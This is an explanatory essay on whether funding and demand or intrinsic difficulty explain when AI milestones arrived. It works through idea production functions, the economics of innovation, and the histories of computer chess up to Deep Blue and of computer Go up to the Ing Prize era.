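# Whether Market Demand or Intrinsic Difficulty Explains the Timing of AI Capability Milestones

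## What it means for demand or difficulty to set the date of a milestone

A capability milestone in artificial intelligence (AI) is the first time an AI system does a stated task at a stated level, such as beating a professional Go player without a handicap. Some milestones came decades after people first wanted them, and others came well before experts expected them. A milestone may be late either because few people were paid to work on it, or because the problem was hard and the ideas, data or computing power it needed did not yet exist.

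Board games are the standard case. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. The comparable wins in the East Asian board game Go came almost twenty years later, when AlphaGo, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in 2017. Either Go had been neglected in the meantime, or it was harder for a computer, or some of both. How much each factor contributed matters outside Go, because it affects what to expect when a field that had little money gets more.

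### The terms of the dispute

Demand here means what buyers, sponsors or governments would pay for a capability, plus the publicity or prestige it would bring its developer. A company may profit from headlines about its game-playing program even if it never sells a copy. Effort means the researchers, engineers, money and computing time that people actually put into a problem. Intrinsic difficulty means how much effort, and which ideas, data and computing power, a problem needs, regardless of the demand for a solution.

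An enabling input is something a milestone needs that people mostly developed for other purposes, such as cheap chips, large datasets or a general learning method. Enabling inputs make the two explanations harder to separate. If a Go program had to wait for fast graphics chips, then the game was too hard for earlier hardware, but the chips themselves came from demand for video games.

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. A neural network is a program made of many simple arithmetic units connected by adjustable numbers called weights. Training automatically changes those weights, a little at a time, until the network does its task well. A verifiable task is one whose result a computer can easily check, such as playing a game, writing a program that has tests or writing a formal proof.

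Elo ratings measure playing strength, and the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. With a gap of 100 points, the stronger player scores about 64 per cent, counting a draw as half a win. With a gap of 200 points, the score is about 76 per cent. Go players also measure strength in handicap stones, which are free moves for the weaker player at the start of the game. A program that needs nine stones for an even contest with a professional is nine stones weaker. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, estimated that chess programs improved by around fifty Elo points a year over the long run and Go programs by about one stone a year. A stone is worth a different number of Elo points at different levels of play, so these figures alone do not show which game's programs were improving faster.

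### A formula for progress

Economists have a compact way of writing down how effort and difficulty combine, the idea production function:

growth rate of A = θ · E^λ · A^(−β)

The economist Charles Jones introduced this form in 1995 to describe the productivity of whole economies. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) applies it to software, including chess programs.

| Symbol | Meaning | Incentive or difficulty |
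|---|---|---|
| A | The level of technology reached so far, for example the efficiency of a chess program | The thing to explain |
| E | Effort at a given moment | Incentive |
| λ | How far extra effort speeds up progress at that moment; below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work | Difficulty, though it limits what incentives can buy |
| β | How quickly progress slows as A rises and the easier ideas run out | Difficulty |
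| θ | How productive effort is in this field in general | Difficulty; a new enabling input can raise it |

Demand can change the date of a milestone only by changing E, and the other terms determine how far a given change in E moves the date.

Whether progress in A appears to accelerate also depends on the scale used to measure it. In Grace's example, a chess program's speed keeps doubling, so the number of positions it examines grows exponentially, but its Elo rating rises linearly. The formula suits measures of A that would eventually grow exponentially if effort did, so efficiency is a more natural choice than Elo points.

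Erdil and colleagues solve the equation for the effort needed to move from one level, A₁, to a higher one, A₂. The answer is that

(A₂^β − A₁^β) / β = θ × (the sum of E^λ over the whole period).

If λ equals 1, the sum on the right is total effort, in researcher-years. Each milestone then takes a fixed number of researcher-years, regardless of how many people work on it at once.

Suppose a problem takes 1,000 researcher-years to solve, so a team of 20 would need 50 years. In year 30, with 600 researcher-years done, a rich sponsor expands the team to 200. The remaining 400 researcher-years then take two years, and the solution arrives in year 32 instead of year 50. At the old pace, those two years of progress would have taken 20. This is a trend break, or progress well ahead of what the previous rate of improvement predicted, and its size is measured in years of past progress. It came from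 adding researchers, not from a new idea. It was possible because the field was uncrowded, meaning that so few resources had gone into the problem that one well-funded newcomer could move far ahead.

The result depends on λ. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes a value of 3/4, following earlier work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that value, a team ten times as large works only about 5.6 times as fast, and the last stretch takes three and a half years, which is still a large break from the trend.

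A second problem needs 1,000 times more computation than its sponsors can afford today, but they already have the method and everything else they need. Computation per dollar doubles every two years, and ten doublings multiply it by about 1,000, so the milestone arrives in about 20 years on a constant budget. Extra researchers would not make it arrive sooner. A tenfold budget would replace about 3.3 of the ten doublings, saving about 6.6 years.

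Both problems were about 20 years from being solved when funding increased. Ten times the effort cut the wait to two years for the problem worked on by the team of twenty, and to a little over 13 for the one that depended on cheaper chips. Anyone who claims that a milestone was late for lack of demand is in effect claiming that it was more like the first problem than the second.

Real research effort combines people and machines, and it can grow without any decision to spend more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) computes its growth as an average of the growth in human labour, compute for experiments and compute for running AI systems, each weighted by its share of spending. Suppose a laboratory has a flat budget and spends half of it on compute whose price halves every two years. By this formula, its effort doubles every four years. Before calling effort "constant", an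 analyst has to decide whether to credit that growth to the laboratory's sponsors or to the chip industry, which is partly a matter of accounting.

### Why an empty field is weak evidence of neglect

Few people worked on some of the late milestones. People avoid problems that look hard, so low effort can itself be a result of difficulty, and it doesn't prove that neglect made those milestones late.

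*Market Size in Innovation* (Acemoglu and Linn, 2004) models how profit and scientific difficulty determine spending on drug research. Companies are free to research any disease, and the rate at which their spending produces successes depends on how tractable the science is. In equilibrium, annual research spending on a disease equals the annual profit from owning the best drug minus the yearly interest on the average cost of one success, or zero if that difference is negative.

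For example, if the interest rate is 5 per cent, a success costs $1 billion on average, and the best drug earns $200 million a year, the interest is $50 million a year and companies spend $150 million a year on research. If the science were ten times harder, a success would cost $10 billion and the interest would be $500 million a year. That is more than the drug earns, so companies would spend nothing. Patients would want the drug as much as before, but an outsider who counted researchers would find none and might call the field neglected.

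Progress also affects demand. As Acemoglu and Linn observe, better products have larger markets, so a field that is advancing will attract buyers and then money. Companies also respond to the difficulty they expect, and their expectations may be wrong. If there was demand for a solution to a moderately hard problem, but nobody worked on it because everybody believed it was hopeless, neither explanation would fit neatly.

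The effects of demand and difficulty are not easy to separate statistically. If a growing team makes slower progress, the cause may be crowding (a low λ) or the exhaustion of easy ideas (a high β), and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes how hard the two are to disentangle. Measuring effort is harder still. For a chess program, one could count the people who work on leading chess programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software, and in a young field the narrow count can grow much faster than the broad one. Erdil and colleagues quote Bloom and colleagues, who gave up on studying the falling price of light, an otherwise attractive case, because electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed to it and they could not construct one series for all the relevant research. Many AI milestones also drew on several kinds of research that are hard to combine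 into one measure.

### Demand-pull and technology-push

Economists have argued since the 1960s over whether invention in general follows the market, a view called demand-pull, or advances in knowledge, a view called technology-push.

Jacob Schmookler made the classic case for demand. In *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge*, Schmookler (1962) asked what determines how long an invention takes to appear once the knowledge it requires exists, which is also the question of what sets a milestone's date. He expected the answer to lie mainly in anticipated costs and benefits. His best evidence came from American railroads, where patents, investment and share prices rose and fell together for about a century. Turning points in patents generally came one to three years after those in investment, though delay at the patent office accounted for part of that lag. This order made it unlikely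 that waves of invention were causing the waves of investment.

Schmookler's assistants also compiled histories of about 1,000 important inventions in railroads, farming, papermaking and petroleum refining. They found only one or two cases in which a scientific discovery had directly prompted the invention. For most of the inventions, the records gave no prompting cause, which makes this count weaker evidence. Schmookler concluded that science in these industries was "like a book on a reference shelf", which inventors took down when they needed it.

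The image applies only if the book is already on the shelf, and Schmookler accepted that discoveries sometimes played a permissive role, especially in inventions that depended on chemistry. He also limited his conclusion about railroad investment to the period after the pioneer inventions that made railroads possible. A first victory over a Go professional looks more like a pioneer invention than like a later improvement to a locomotive, so his evidence is weakest for AI milestones of this kind.

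Later work also found that demand affected invention, but less strongly. Scherer (1982), in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention*, sorted patents from 443 large American companies by the industries that would use them. Differences in investment accounted for about 54 per cent of the variation between industries in inventions of production equipment, compared with 85 to 92 per cent in Schmookler's smaller sample. For industrial materials, purchases accounted for only 15 per cent. A field's technological opportunities also mattered.

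Nathan Rosenberg, an economic historian, wrote the best-known replies. In *Science, invention, and economic growth* (1976), he granted that the huge research budgets of the post-war years had shown that invention responds to economic need, but he objected on the question of what inventing costs. Thirtle and Ruttan (1986), in *The Role of Demand and Supply*, quote the conditions he thought a supply-side account had to meet: science and technology must advance partly in an order set by their own internal logic or complexity; that order must affect the direction and timing of invention; and the cost of inventing must differ between industries as a result. For example, people in 1700 surely wanted a cure for infections as badly as people in 1940 did, but no sum of money could have bought them penicillin.

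In *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, Mowery and Rosenberg (1979) reviewed the empirical studies that had credited demand with the dominant role in innovation, and judged that claim "by no means conclusively demonstrated". They complained that most of the studies used "demand" so loosely that it included other influences. In their view, demand is necessary but not sufficient for innovation. Their criticism could also apply to the definition used here, which counts prestige as payment. Unless somebody named a sum or committed resources before a milestone, it is too easy to conclude afterwards that demand for it did or did not exist.

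How far back one looks also affects the answer. Thirtle and Ruttan describe HINDSIGHT, a study for the US Department of Defense that traced the research behind 20 weapons systems over about 20 years and found that military need had motivated most of it. Studies for the National Science Foundation looked much further back and attributed far more to basic science. Both findings can be correct, because engineers who have a budget and a goal in the last few years before an invention draw on knowledge from earlier decades. The explanation for an AI milestone can depend on the period studied in the same way. Thirtle and Ruttan thought the argument over which matters more was misplaced, since demand can strongly influence where research money goes, while new knowledge opens up possibilities that money alone would not.

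More recent studies have tried to isolate one cause at a time. Acemoglu and Linn used the ageing of the American baby-boom generation, which changed drug markets for reasons unrelated to scientific progress. It shrank the markets for drugs that young people take and enlarged those for the middle-aged. A 1 per cent increase in the potential market for a class of drugs led to about 4 per cent more new non-generic drugs. Because a 1 per cent rise in their measure of potential market went with a rise of roughly 4 per cent in the actual market, innovation grew about in proportion to sales. This is good evidence that demand influences invention, at least in an industry that has an established method and many targets to choose from.

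Demand may not affect the earlier research that a milestone depends on. Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins, in *Market Size and Research Evidence from the Pharmaceutical Industry*, studied Medicare Part D, which extended prescription-drug coverage to older Americans, and found no causal effect of market size on biomedical research in the following decade. If AI is similar, buyers can speed up the last steps towards a milestone but have little influence over when the underlying ideas appear.

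Hötte (2023), in *Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change*, more firmly favored technology as the explanation. The study followed 307 US manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2012, linking them by the goods they sold one another and by the patents they cited. Industries grew faster and patented more when the industries whose patents they built on had been inventive. The study found no support for demand-pull as a driver of growth or innovation. Hötte lists limits to the data, including that patents capture radical inventions better than the spread and use of technology. Earlier research had also found support for both forces. Her result is in tension with the drug study, but the two measure different things. Acemoglu and Linn used demographic change, a source of demand from outside the industry, whereas Hötte's regressions have to infer demand from ordinary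 market growth, which technology was also affecting.

### Telling the causes apart in a single case

A single milestone, such as AlphaGo's victory, provides only one date, which is too little data for a regression. The evidence for what set that date is therefore circumstantial, and four kinds of it are useful.

A large prize that goes unclaimed for years, as the top prize for computer Go did until the competition ended in 2000, is evidence that somebody was willing to pay, so it counts in favour of difficulty, particularly if capable teams tried and failed. But the prize has to be large relative to the work. At $200,000 per researcher-year, $1 million pays for five researcher-years, and the first problem above needed a thousand, so a prize of that size may leave a field almost as neglected as before.

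The clearest test of whether neglect delayed a milestone is a sudden rise in effort with no new method. If the milestone follows quickly, earlier funding would probably have produced it sooner. If nothing happens, a lack of funding was not the obstacle. Such cases are rare because large new teams tend to bring or invent new methods, and critics can then argue over whether the funding led to the new method or merely coincided with it.

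The opposite pattern, a new method with no rise in effort, suggests that a missing idea had held up progress. Erdil and colleagues chart the efficiency of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, from 2013 to 2024 and find a conspicuous jump in 2020, when its developers introduced neural-network methods. Grace suggests as a rule of thumb that a jump in progress probably has some cause other than a change in the number of people in the field, since that number is usually stable over a few years. The rule is sensible for Stockfish, but it is unreliable when a well-funded laboratory has just entered a field of hobbyists.

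A jump is not remarkable in itself, either. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) examined 29 capabilities of electronic components in detail and found that 78 per cent of episodes of substantial advance lasted a single year. Across a wider set of 204 capabilities, data on the range of products and manufacturers in the market did not improve forecasts of the next advance. They point out that such data do not measure demand directly, but the result suggests that one can know a lot about a market and still not know when its technology will advance.

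Finally, the cost of repeating a result later can help show what set its date. If a small team can match it on hardware from the original date, neither newer chips nor a large budget was strictly necessary, and the earlier obstacle was a missing idea or a lack of attention. If repeating it still takes an enormous amount of computation, then computation probably did set the date. The comparison has to allow for the advantages of imitators, who know the result is possible, have often read how it was done, and use cheaper machines. With computation per dollar doubling every two years, a result should cost about a thirtieth as much after ten years even without better methods. If it costs a thousandth as much, better methods account for the other factor of thirty.

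## Computer chess, 1950–1997: steady sponsorship and steady progress

Universities, a computer manufacturer, a prize fund and buyers of home software all supported computer chess at some time between 1950 and 1997, and the programs kept getting stronger. But chess also suited the computers of the period unusually well, so its progress isn't necessarily evidence that funding speeds progress.

### How a program chooses a move

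The mathematician Claude Shannon published the basic design for a chess-playing program in 1950. According to *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011), Shannon picked chess partly because its rules and goal are sharply defined, and partly because it seemed neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult.

A program of this kind lists every legal move, then every reply to each move, and so on, building a tree of possible games. Programmers call one move by one player a ply. A typical position offers about 38 legal moves, so looking two plies ahead gives 1,444 possible sequences, and looking four plies ahead gives about 2 million. A full game of 84 plies would give more than 10^130. No computer could examine them all, so the program stops after a few plies and estimates who is winning.

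The program roughly estimates a position's value by counting the pieces: 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. It then works backwards through the tree of possible moves, assuming that White will always choose the highest score and Black the lowest, a rule called minimax.

Alpha-beta pruning saves a chess program work without changing the result of its search. Suppose White can move either a bishop or a queen, and Black's best reply to the bishop move leaves the game level, a score of 0. If the program then finds a reply to the queen move that wins a pawn for Black, a score of −1, it can reject the queen move without checking Black's other replies, because Black would not choose one that was better for White. Hsu (1999) explains in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that pruning lets a program search about twice as deep, provided that it examines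 the best moves first. Each extra ply then multiplies the work by about six, the square root of 38, instead of by 38.

A program that stops searching at a fixed depth can misjudge a position in the middle of an exchange. If the search ends just after White's queen takes a pawn, the program counts the extra pawn and misses Black's capture of the queen. Programs therefore follow sequences of captures beyond the fixed depth. Hsu cites an early measurement in which this extension was worth four extra plies. The extension usually makes the search only two to four times as large.

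Counting pieces is a crude way to judge a chess position, but a large advantage in pieces usually wins, so a program could usefully search for moves that improve the count. A faster computer could search deeper and play better without any new ideas. This method was of little use in Go, which offers many more moves in each position.

### Who paid, and for what

The first sponsors were institutions that owned computers and let their staff use them for chess. Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, lists work at Manchester University, Bell Labs, Los Alamos and the RAND Corporation. UC Irvine's *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997) describes a program from the late 1950s that ran on an IBM 704 and took eight minutes to look four plies ahead.

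Researchers sometimes had to defend the expense. In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod justified his use of costly computer time by calling chess the drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists breed for experiments. Ensmenger thinks chess owed this status to its culture as much as to its rules. Educated people regarded it as a sign of intelligence, and many early programmers played it. Its ratings and tournaments also let researchers show measurable progress every year. This was valuable in the 1970s, when Britain's critical Lighthill Report led to cuts in AI funding. The Cold War made matches between American and Soviet programs more dramatic.

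Home users also bought chess programs. Peter Jennings wrote Microchess in 1976 to fit into about a thousand bytes of memory, and it later became the first microcomputer software package to sell more than 50,000 copies.

In 1980 the Fredkin Prize offered $100,000 for the first program to beat a reigning world champion, with smaller awards for earlier milestones. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, five graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University received one of these, worth $10,000, in 1989 for their machine Deep Thought. The main prize went unclaimed for 17 years, until three members of the Deep Blue team shared it, as the Los Angeles Times' *IBM Deep Blue Team Gets $100,000 Prize* reported. At the $200,000 per researcher-year assumed earlier, the main prize would have paid for six months of one person's work, so it could not have financed the teams that wanted to win it.

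IBM hired Feng-hsiung Hsu, Murray Campbell and Thomas Anantharaman from the Deep Thought team around 1989, and Joe Hoane replaced Anantharaman soon afterwards. Chabris's *The Last Human Champion?* put the work at IBM up to the first Deep Blue match, in February 1996, at almost 25 person-years, and the price of the supercomputer that controlled the chess chips at $2.5 million. The team had five members in 1997, according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997). Estimates of the total cost are rough. *Deep Blue victory still a milestone 10 years later* (Alterio, 2007) gave about $5 million for the whole effort, but Business Standard reported in 1997 that IBM spent about that much on staging the second match alone.

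IBM's return was publicity. The Association for Computing Machinery, which sponsored the 1996 match, valued the free coverage in the United States at over $125 million, and Schaeffer and Plaat quote an IBM figure of over $250 million. Both organisations had reasons to choose a high number, but even a tenth of the lower one would have exceeded $5 million. IBM did not act as if it expected this. Chabris reports that the project came close to cancellation more than once, and for years it employed only three people. Measured afterwards, the demand for a win over the champion was far larger than the effort anyone had put into achieving one.

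### From Deep Thought to Deep Blue

Kasparov beat Deep Thought 2–0 in 1989. *Deep Blue System Overview* (Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, 1995) explains how the team calculated the speed it would need to beat him. Kasparov's rating was about 350 points higher than the machine's, and he could perhaps gain another 200 by studying its games. Earlier experiments suggested that each extra ply was worth about 200 points, so closing a 550-point gap required three more plies. Each ply required a sixfold increase in speed, so three required a 216-fold increase. Deep Thought examined about 700,000 positions a second, which put the target at roughly 150 million.

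*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) gives the hardware and speed of each machine in the series. The information on Deep Thought 2's speed and strength comes from the 1995 paper.

| Machine | Chess chips | Positions per second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Thought, 1988 | Usually 2 | About 700,000 | First machine to beat a grandmaster in a tournament |
| Deep Thought 2, 1991–95 | Up to 24 | 3–5 million | About 200 points weaker than Kasparov |
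| Deep Blue, 1996 | 216 | 50–100 million | Lost to Kasparov, 4–2 |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 480 | 126 million on average | Beat Kasparov, 3.5–2.5 |

In 1997, Deep Blue could examine about 23 billion positions in the three minutes available for an average move, and it typically searched every line to a depth of about 12 plies. The 1989 forecast was close, though partly because the team had designed the machine to meet it. Outsiders' forecasts were much less accurate. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), the AI researcher Drew McDermott admitted that he had told students after the 1996 match that computers would need many more years. Most experts expected Kasparov to win the rematch comfortably.

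### Fifty points a year, and the share due to hardware

Grace's trend of about fifty Elo points a year covers four decades, and two well-known programs roughly fit it. According to ChessBase, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's MacHack VI beat a player rated 1500 in 1967. Hsu put Deep Blue's performance in 1997 at about 2875. That is a gain of 1,375 points in 30 years, or about 46 a year, although the six games Deep Blue played in its 1997 match are too few for a reliable rating.

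Grace attributes roughly half of the progress to better hardware and calls the estimates very noisy. Grace calculates how many points faster computers should have added and credits the rest to software.

The best early evidence came from Ken Thompson of Bell Labs, who in the 1970s played versions of his machine Belle against each other, changing only the search speed. Between ratings of 1400 and 2000, each extra ply of search depth added about 200 points. Each ply required a sixfold increase in speed, or about 2.6 doublings, so one doubling was worth about 77 points. If speed doubled every two years, hardware alone would have added 39 points a year, more than three-quarters of the total yearly gain.

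But Thompson's gains shrank above a rating of 2000, the level of the best programs around 1980. Hsu and colleagues reported no such decline with the faster machines of the 1980s. Chess forums later used a rule of thumb of 60 points per doubling. In 2008 the Swedish organisation that rates chess programs moved to computers with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores, and the average program gained 120 points. Grace deducted the probable effect of the extra cores and a newer operating system, and attributed between zero and 30 points to the doubling of speed. On the same two-year assumption, 60 points per doubling would make the hardware share 60 per cent, and 30 points would make it 30 per cent. "Half" is a reasonable middle value, but the evidence doesn't support a more precise figure.

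A comparison from the Deep Blue project shows that results could depend heavily on things other than speed. In early 1997 a fault slowed a single chess chip to about the speed of the fastest commercial program on a personal computer. The chip still won all ten games against two leading commercial programs, and Hsu inferred that it had an advantage of at least 200 rating points. He warned that ratings from games like these were a poor measure of real playing strength, because the chess-chip systems had repeatedly exploited the same weaknesses in their opponents.

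Some of the progress attributed to hardware also came from work on chess itself. Deep Blue's chips were built only to play chess, and their first version took more than three years to design.

### Would more money have brought 1997 forward?

IBM's support probably brought forward the date of Deep Blue's 1997 victory. Between Deep Thought in 1988 and Deep Blue in 1997, search speed rose about 180-fold. If computation per dollar doubled every two years, a team with a constant budget could have expected a 23-fold increase. The remaining factor of eight came from better chess chips and many more of them, and is equivalent to three doublings, or six years of ordinary hardware progress. If computation per dollar doubled every 18 months instead, the estimated time saved falls to about two years.

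Without IBM, somebody would probably still have reached the milestone by 2006, nine years after Deep Blue. That year the commercial program Deep Fritz beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, and a few months later its home version cost $137.50.

A larger team might have saved a few more years. IBM's early plans called for a machine with 1,000 chess processors by 1992, which Chabris judged too ambitious for three people, and Hsu worked on the new chip alone for years. Adding chips was not the main constraint. Hsu wrote that anyone willing to pay could have used the same chips to build a machine more than a hundred times faster than the 1997 Deep Blue, because IBM already made supercomputers large enough to control that many chips.

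The 1996 machine lacked chess knowledge. Kasparov found its weaknesses during the match and won the last two games. Campbell and colleagues then decided that its search was good enough and spent most of the following year improving how it scored positions. Chabris reports that even before the 1996 match they had found more improvements than they had time to make. The work required skilled people, and a team of ten could probably have done it sooner. IBM might have won in 1993 or 1994 if it had known in 1989 what the publicity would be worth.

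More money could not have produced a computer world champion decades earlier. In 1957 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would hold the title within ten years. If the price of computation halved every two years, the equivalent of IBM's $2.5 million supercomputer would have cost almost $60 billion in 1967 and about $2.5 billion in 1976, not counting the chess chips that did most of the searching. More researchers might have found software that needed less speed, but a reduction of tens of thousands of times is implausible. Chess was therefore mostly like the earlier example of a problem that had to wait for cheaper computation, although the number of engineers mattered in the last few years.

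### Very fast fruit flies

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, objected to what the sponsors' money had rewarded. In *Science* in 1997, in a passage that Ensmenger quotes, he compared computer chess to what genetics would have been if researchers had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race. There would have been some science, he wrote, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies". In another version, quoted in HiLobrow's *Chess Match (11)* (2010), he blamed the competitive and commercial side of computer chess.

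Money can influence which method researchers use, as well as how soon they reach a milestone. Shannon had described two ways to limit the search. A program could examine all moves to a fixed depth, or only a few promising ones, as people do. He preferred the selective approach. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell wanted chess programs to simulate human thought, and cared whether a program chose a good move for the right reasons. Tournament results did not depend on those reasons. After Chess 4.0, a program that relied on broad search, won the first American computer championships in the early 1970s, programmers almost completely abandoned the selective approach. Ensmenger argues that the Fredkin Prize narrowed the field further, and that computer chess produced few theoretical insights.

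Incentives were only part of the reason for choosing broad search, which was also easy to program and ran on almost any machine. Hsu and colleagues add that selective programs had played badly on the slow computers of Belle's time, and that by the late 1980s all the leading programs had brought back a good deal of selective search. Competition may simply have favoured whatever worked best on the hardware of the day.

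Broad search was probably a good choice for reaching the milestone. It improved with every new generation of computers, whereas a program that thought like a grandmaster depended on discoveries that nobody knew how to make. If sponsors had paid only for humanlike play, Kasparov might have kept his record against computers for longer. McCarthy's complaint is stronger as a point about the rest of AI, which gained less from the victory than Simon and Newell had hoped. By the time Ensmenger was writing, some researchers had turned to Go because faster searching of the same kind was not enough to play it well.

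## Computer Go before 2015: a large prize, small teams and a hard game

In November 1997, six months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the Go program HandTalk played one game against each of three Taiwanese trainee professionals and won two, with an 11-stone handicap. A program that could win without a handicap would have earned over US$1 million, ten times what the Fredkin Prize paid for beating the chess champion, but none came close. This suggests that Go was hard. But most people who wrote Go programs worked alone or in small groups, as one would expect if the game had been neglected.

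### Why the chess method failed

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins, after White receives a few points to make up for Black moving first.

The first player in Go can choose from 361 points. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2012) estimates that a player typically has about 200 possible moves and that a game lasts about 300 turns. With 200 moves at each turn, looking four turns ahead requires examining 1.6 billion sequences, compared with about 2 million in chess.

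The number of moves was probably not the main problem. Bouzy and Cazenave (2001), in *Computer Go*, compared chess with Go on a 9-by-9 board, a small version played for practice. Small-board Go has about 10^40 possible positions and chess about 10^50, yet programs were still weak at small-board Go. Bouzy and Cazenave attributed this to the difficulty of evaluating a position, and rejected the idea that it was because few people had studied the small game. They did not test their explanation, but when a new method of evaluation arrived five years later, its first successes were on the small board.

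A single position shows the difficulty. Suppose Black has walled off a corner of 20 points, with six white stones inside and the other 14 points empty. A group is safe if it surrounds two separate empty spaces, called eyes, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. The white stones have no room to make two eyes, so Black can capture them at any time. Good players recognise that the group is dead, leave it on the board and count all 20 points for Black.

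The closest equivalent to counting pieces in chess is a simple rule that Bouzy and Cazenave describe. Each player scores one for each of their stones and one for each empty point that touches only their stones. Suppose five of the empty points in the corner touch only white stones, four touch only black stones, and the other five touch both colours or neither. The rule gives White 11 and Black 4, which puts White ahead by 7 when Black is really ahead by 20. The error is 27 points, in a game that one or two points may decide.

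A chess program resolves an unfinished exchange by searching until the captures stop. If Black needs ten moves to capture a group of white stones, and White can play anywhere on the board in between, a Go program has to search about 20 plies ahead. Perfect pruning would reduce the 200 moves at each ply to about 14, still leaving around 10^23 positions. At its 1997 speed, Deep Blue would have taken about 26 million years to examine them.

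Programmers therefore tried to write down what good players know. Bouzy's program Indigo linked stones into groups, estimated how many eyes each group could make, decided which groups were dead, gave their points to the other side and then repeated the process. Even deciding whether two stones were connected could take two small searches, one with each player moving first. A chess search calls a quick evaluation millions of times, but evaluating a Go position required searches of its own, so it was slow, and a mistake about one group could ruin the result.

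In his review *AI as Sport*, John McCarthy (1997) argued that Go programs lacked people's more general ability to divide a board into parts, study each part and then consider how the parts interact. He called this "absolutely necessary" for Go and wrote that nobody knew how to make computers do it effectively.

Searching each fight separately could greatly reduce the number of sequences a program has to examine. Suppose a position contains two separate fights, each with ten plausible moves at every turn and each lasting six turns. Searching them separately, once with each player moving first, takes 4 million sequences. Searching them together takes about 4 quadrillion, because there are 20 choices at each of 12 turns. But fights in Go are rarely separate. A stone that saves one group may threaten another, and Bouzy and Cazenave named this dependence as the main obstacle to using the mathematical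 theory of independent games before the last moves.

### The Ing Prize

The million-dollar offer came from a Taiwanese foundation that Ing Chang-Ki set up to promote Go. According to computer-go.info, which lists matches between people and programs, the foundation sponsored a yearly computer tournament from 1985 to 2000. In the later years the winner received NT$200,000, or about US$7,000, and then played three trainee professionals, who were typically in their early teens and about as strong as a European 6-dan amateur. Each handicap had a separate prize, and a program had to win one before trying for the next.

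| Foundation's name for the handicap | Stones | Prize (NT$) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 moves | 17 | 100,000 | Goliath won it in 1991 |
| 14 moves | 15 | 150,000 | HandTalk won it in 1995 |
| 12 moves | 13 | 200,000 | HandTalk won it in 1995 |
| 10 moves | 11 | 250,000 | HandTalk won it in 1997 |
| 8 moves | 9 | 400,000 | Programs failed in 1998, 1999 and 2000 |
| 7 to 4 moves | 8 to 5 | 550,000 to 1,000,000 | No attempt |
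| 3 to 1 moves | 4 to 2 | 2 million to 10 million | No attempt |
| First play | None, but no points for White to offset Black's first move | 20 million | No attempt |
| Even | None | 40 million | No attempt |

Accounts of the best result differ, mainly because the foundation described a handicap as "10 moves" when 11 black stones were on the board before White played. According to the site's news page from the time, computer-go.info (1998), the next challenge was expected to be at ten stones, but the programs played it at nine. The smallest handicap at which a program won a prize was therefore 11 stones.

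The last attempt took place in Guiyang, China, in November 2000. computer-go.info's *2000 Ing Computer Goe World Championships* reports that the program Wulu beat a field of 14 and then lost all three games to local youngsters with a nine-stone handicap. The million-dollar offer expired that year, and a rumoured ten-year extension never happened.

The programs' results with 11-stone handicaps overstated their strength, because their opponents barely knew them. Anyone who had studied a program's mistakes could make it repeat them. *Two Representative Computer Go Games* describes a 1998 game in which Martin Müller gave The Many Faces of Go a 29-stone handicap and still won by six points. Müller was a 6-dan amateur, roughly as strong as the trainees, and Many Faces won the Ing tournament a few months later.

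The prize was small compared with the work needed to win it. A program that won every remaining prize from nine stones down would have earned its developers NT$80.5 million, or about US$2.6 million at the exchange rate of 2000. At the $200,000 per researcher-year assumed earlier, that would have paid for 13 researcher-years. A company that hired ten people for three years would have lost money even if it had won every prize.

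About 96 per cent of the prize money was for wins at handicaps of four stones or fewer. At Grace's rate of one stone a year, a program that needed 11 stones in 1997 would need eight in 2000. A programmer who believed in that trend could hope to win the nine-stone and eight-stone prizes before the offer expired, worth about US$31,000 together. The top prize of a million dollars added almost nothing to the expected winnings, because the chance of winning it was very small. In total, the handicap prizes paid out NT$700,000, or roughly US$25,000.

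Some prizes, such as the later ones for self-driving cars, attract far more work than the prize money covers, because even competing brings publicity. But a company gets little favourable publicity from a Go program that loses to children despite a nine-stone head start. IBM hired the Deep Thought team after the team's chess machine had beaten a grandmaster, when a match with the world champion was a realistic prospect. Sponsors of Go programs had no similar prospect. The difficulty of Go therefore kept demand for the intermediate steps low, even if beating the world champion would have been worth as much in Go as in chess.

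### Buyers and the Japanese state

Go programs also had paying customers. Gelly and colleagues give an estimate of 27 million players worldwide, and the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* reports that a Nintendo version by the British programmer Allan Scarff sold 140,000 copies, compared with more than 50,000 for the chess program Microchess. A second series of tournaments, the FOST Cup in Japan, offered a first prize of 2 million yen (about US$20,000) and attracted 38 programs in both 1997 and 1998.

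Sales supported several full-time programmers but also gave them a reason to keep their methods secret. Bouzy and Cazenave had to rely on personal communications and mailing-list posts for information about the strongest commercial programs. Each developer had to rediscover much of what the others knew. This duplication lowers λ in the idea production function, so extra programmers add less.

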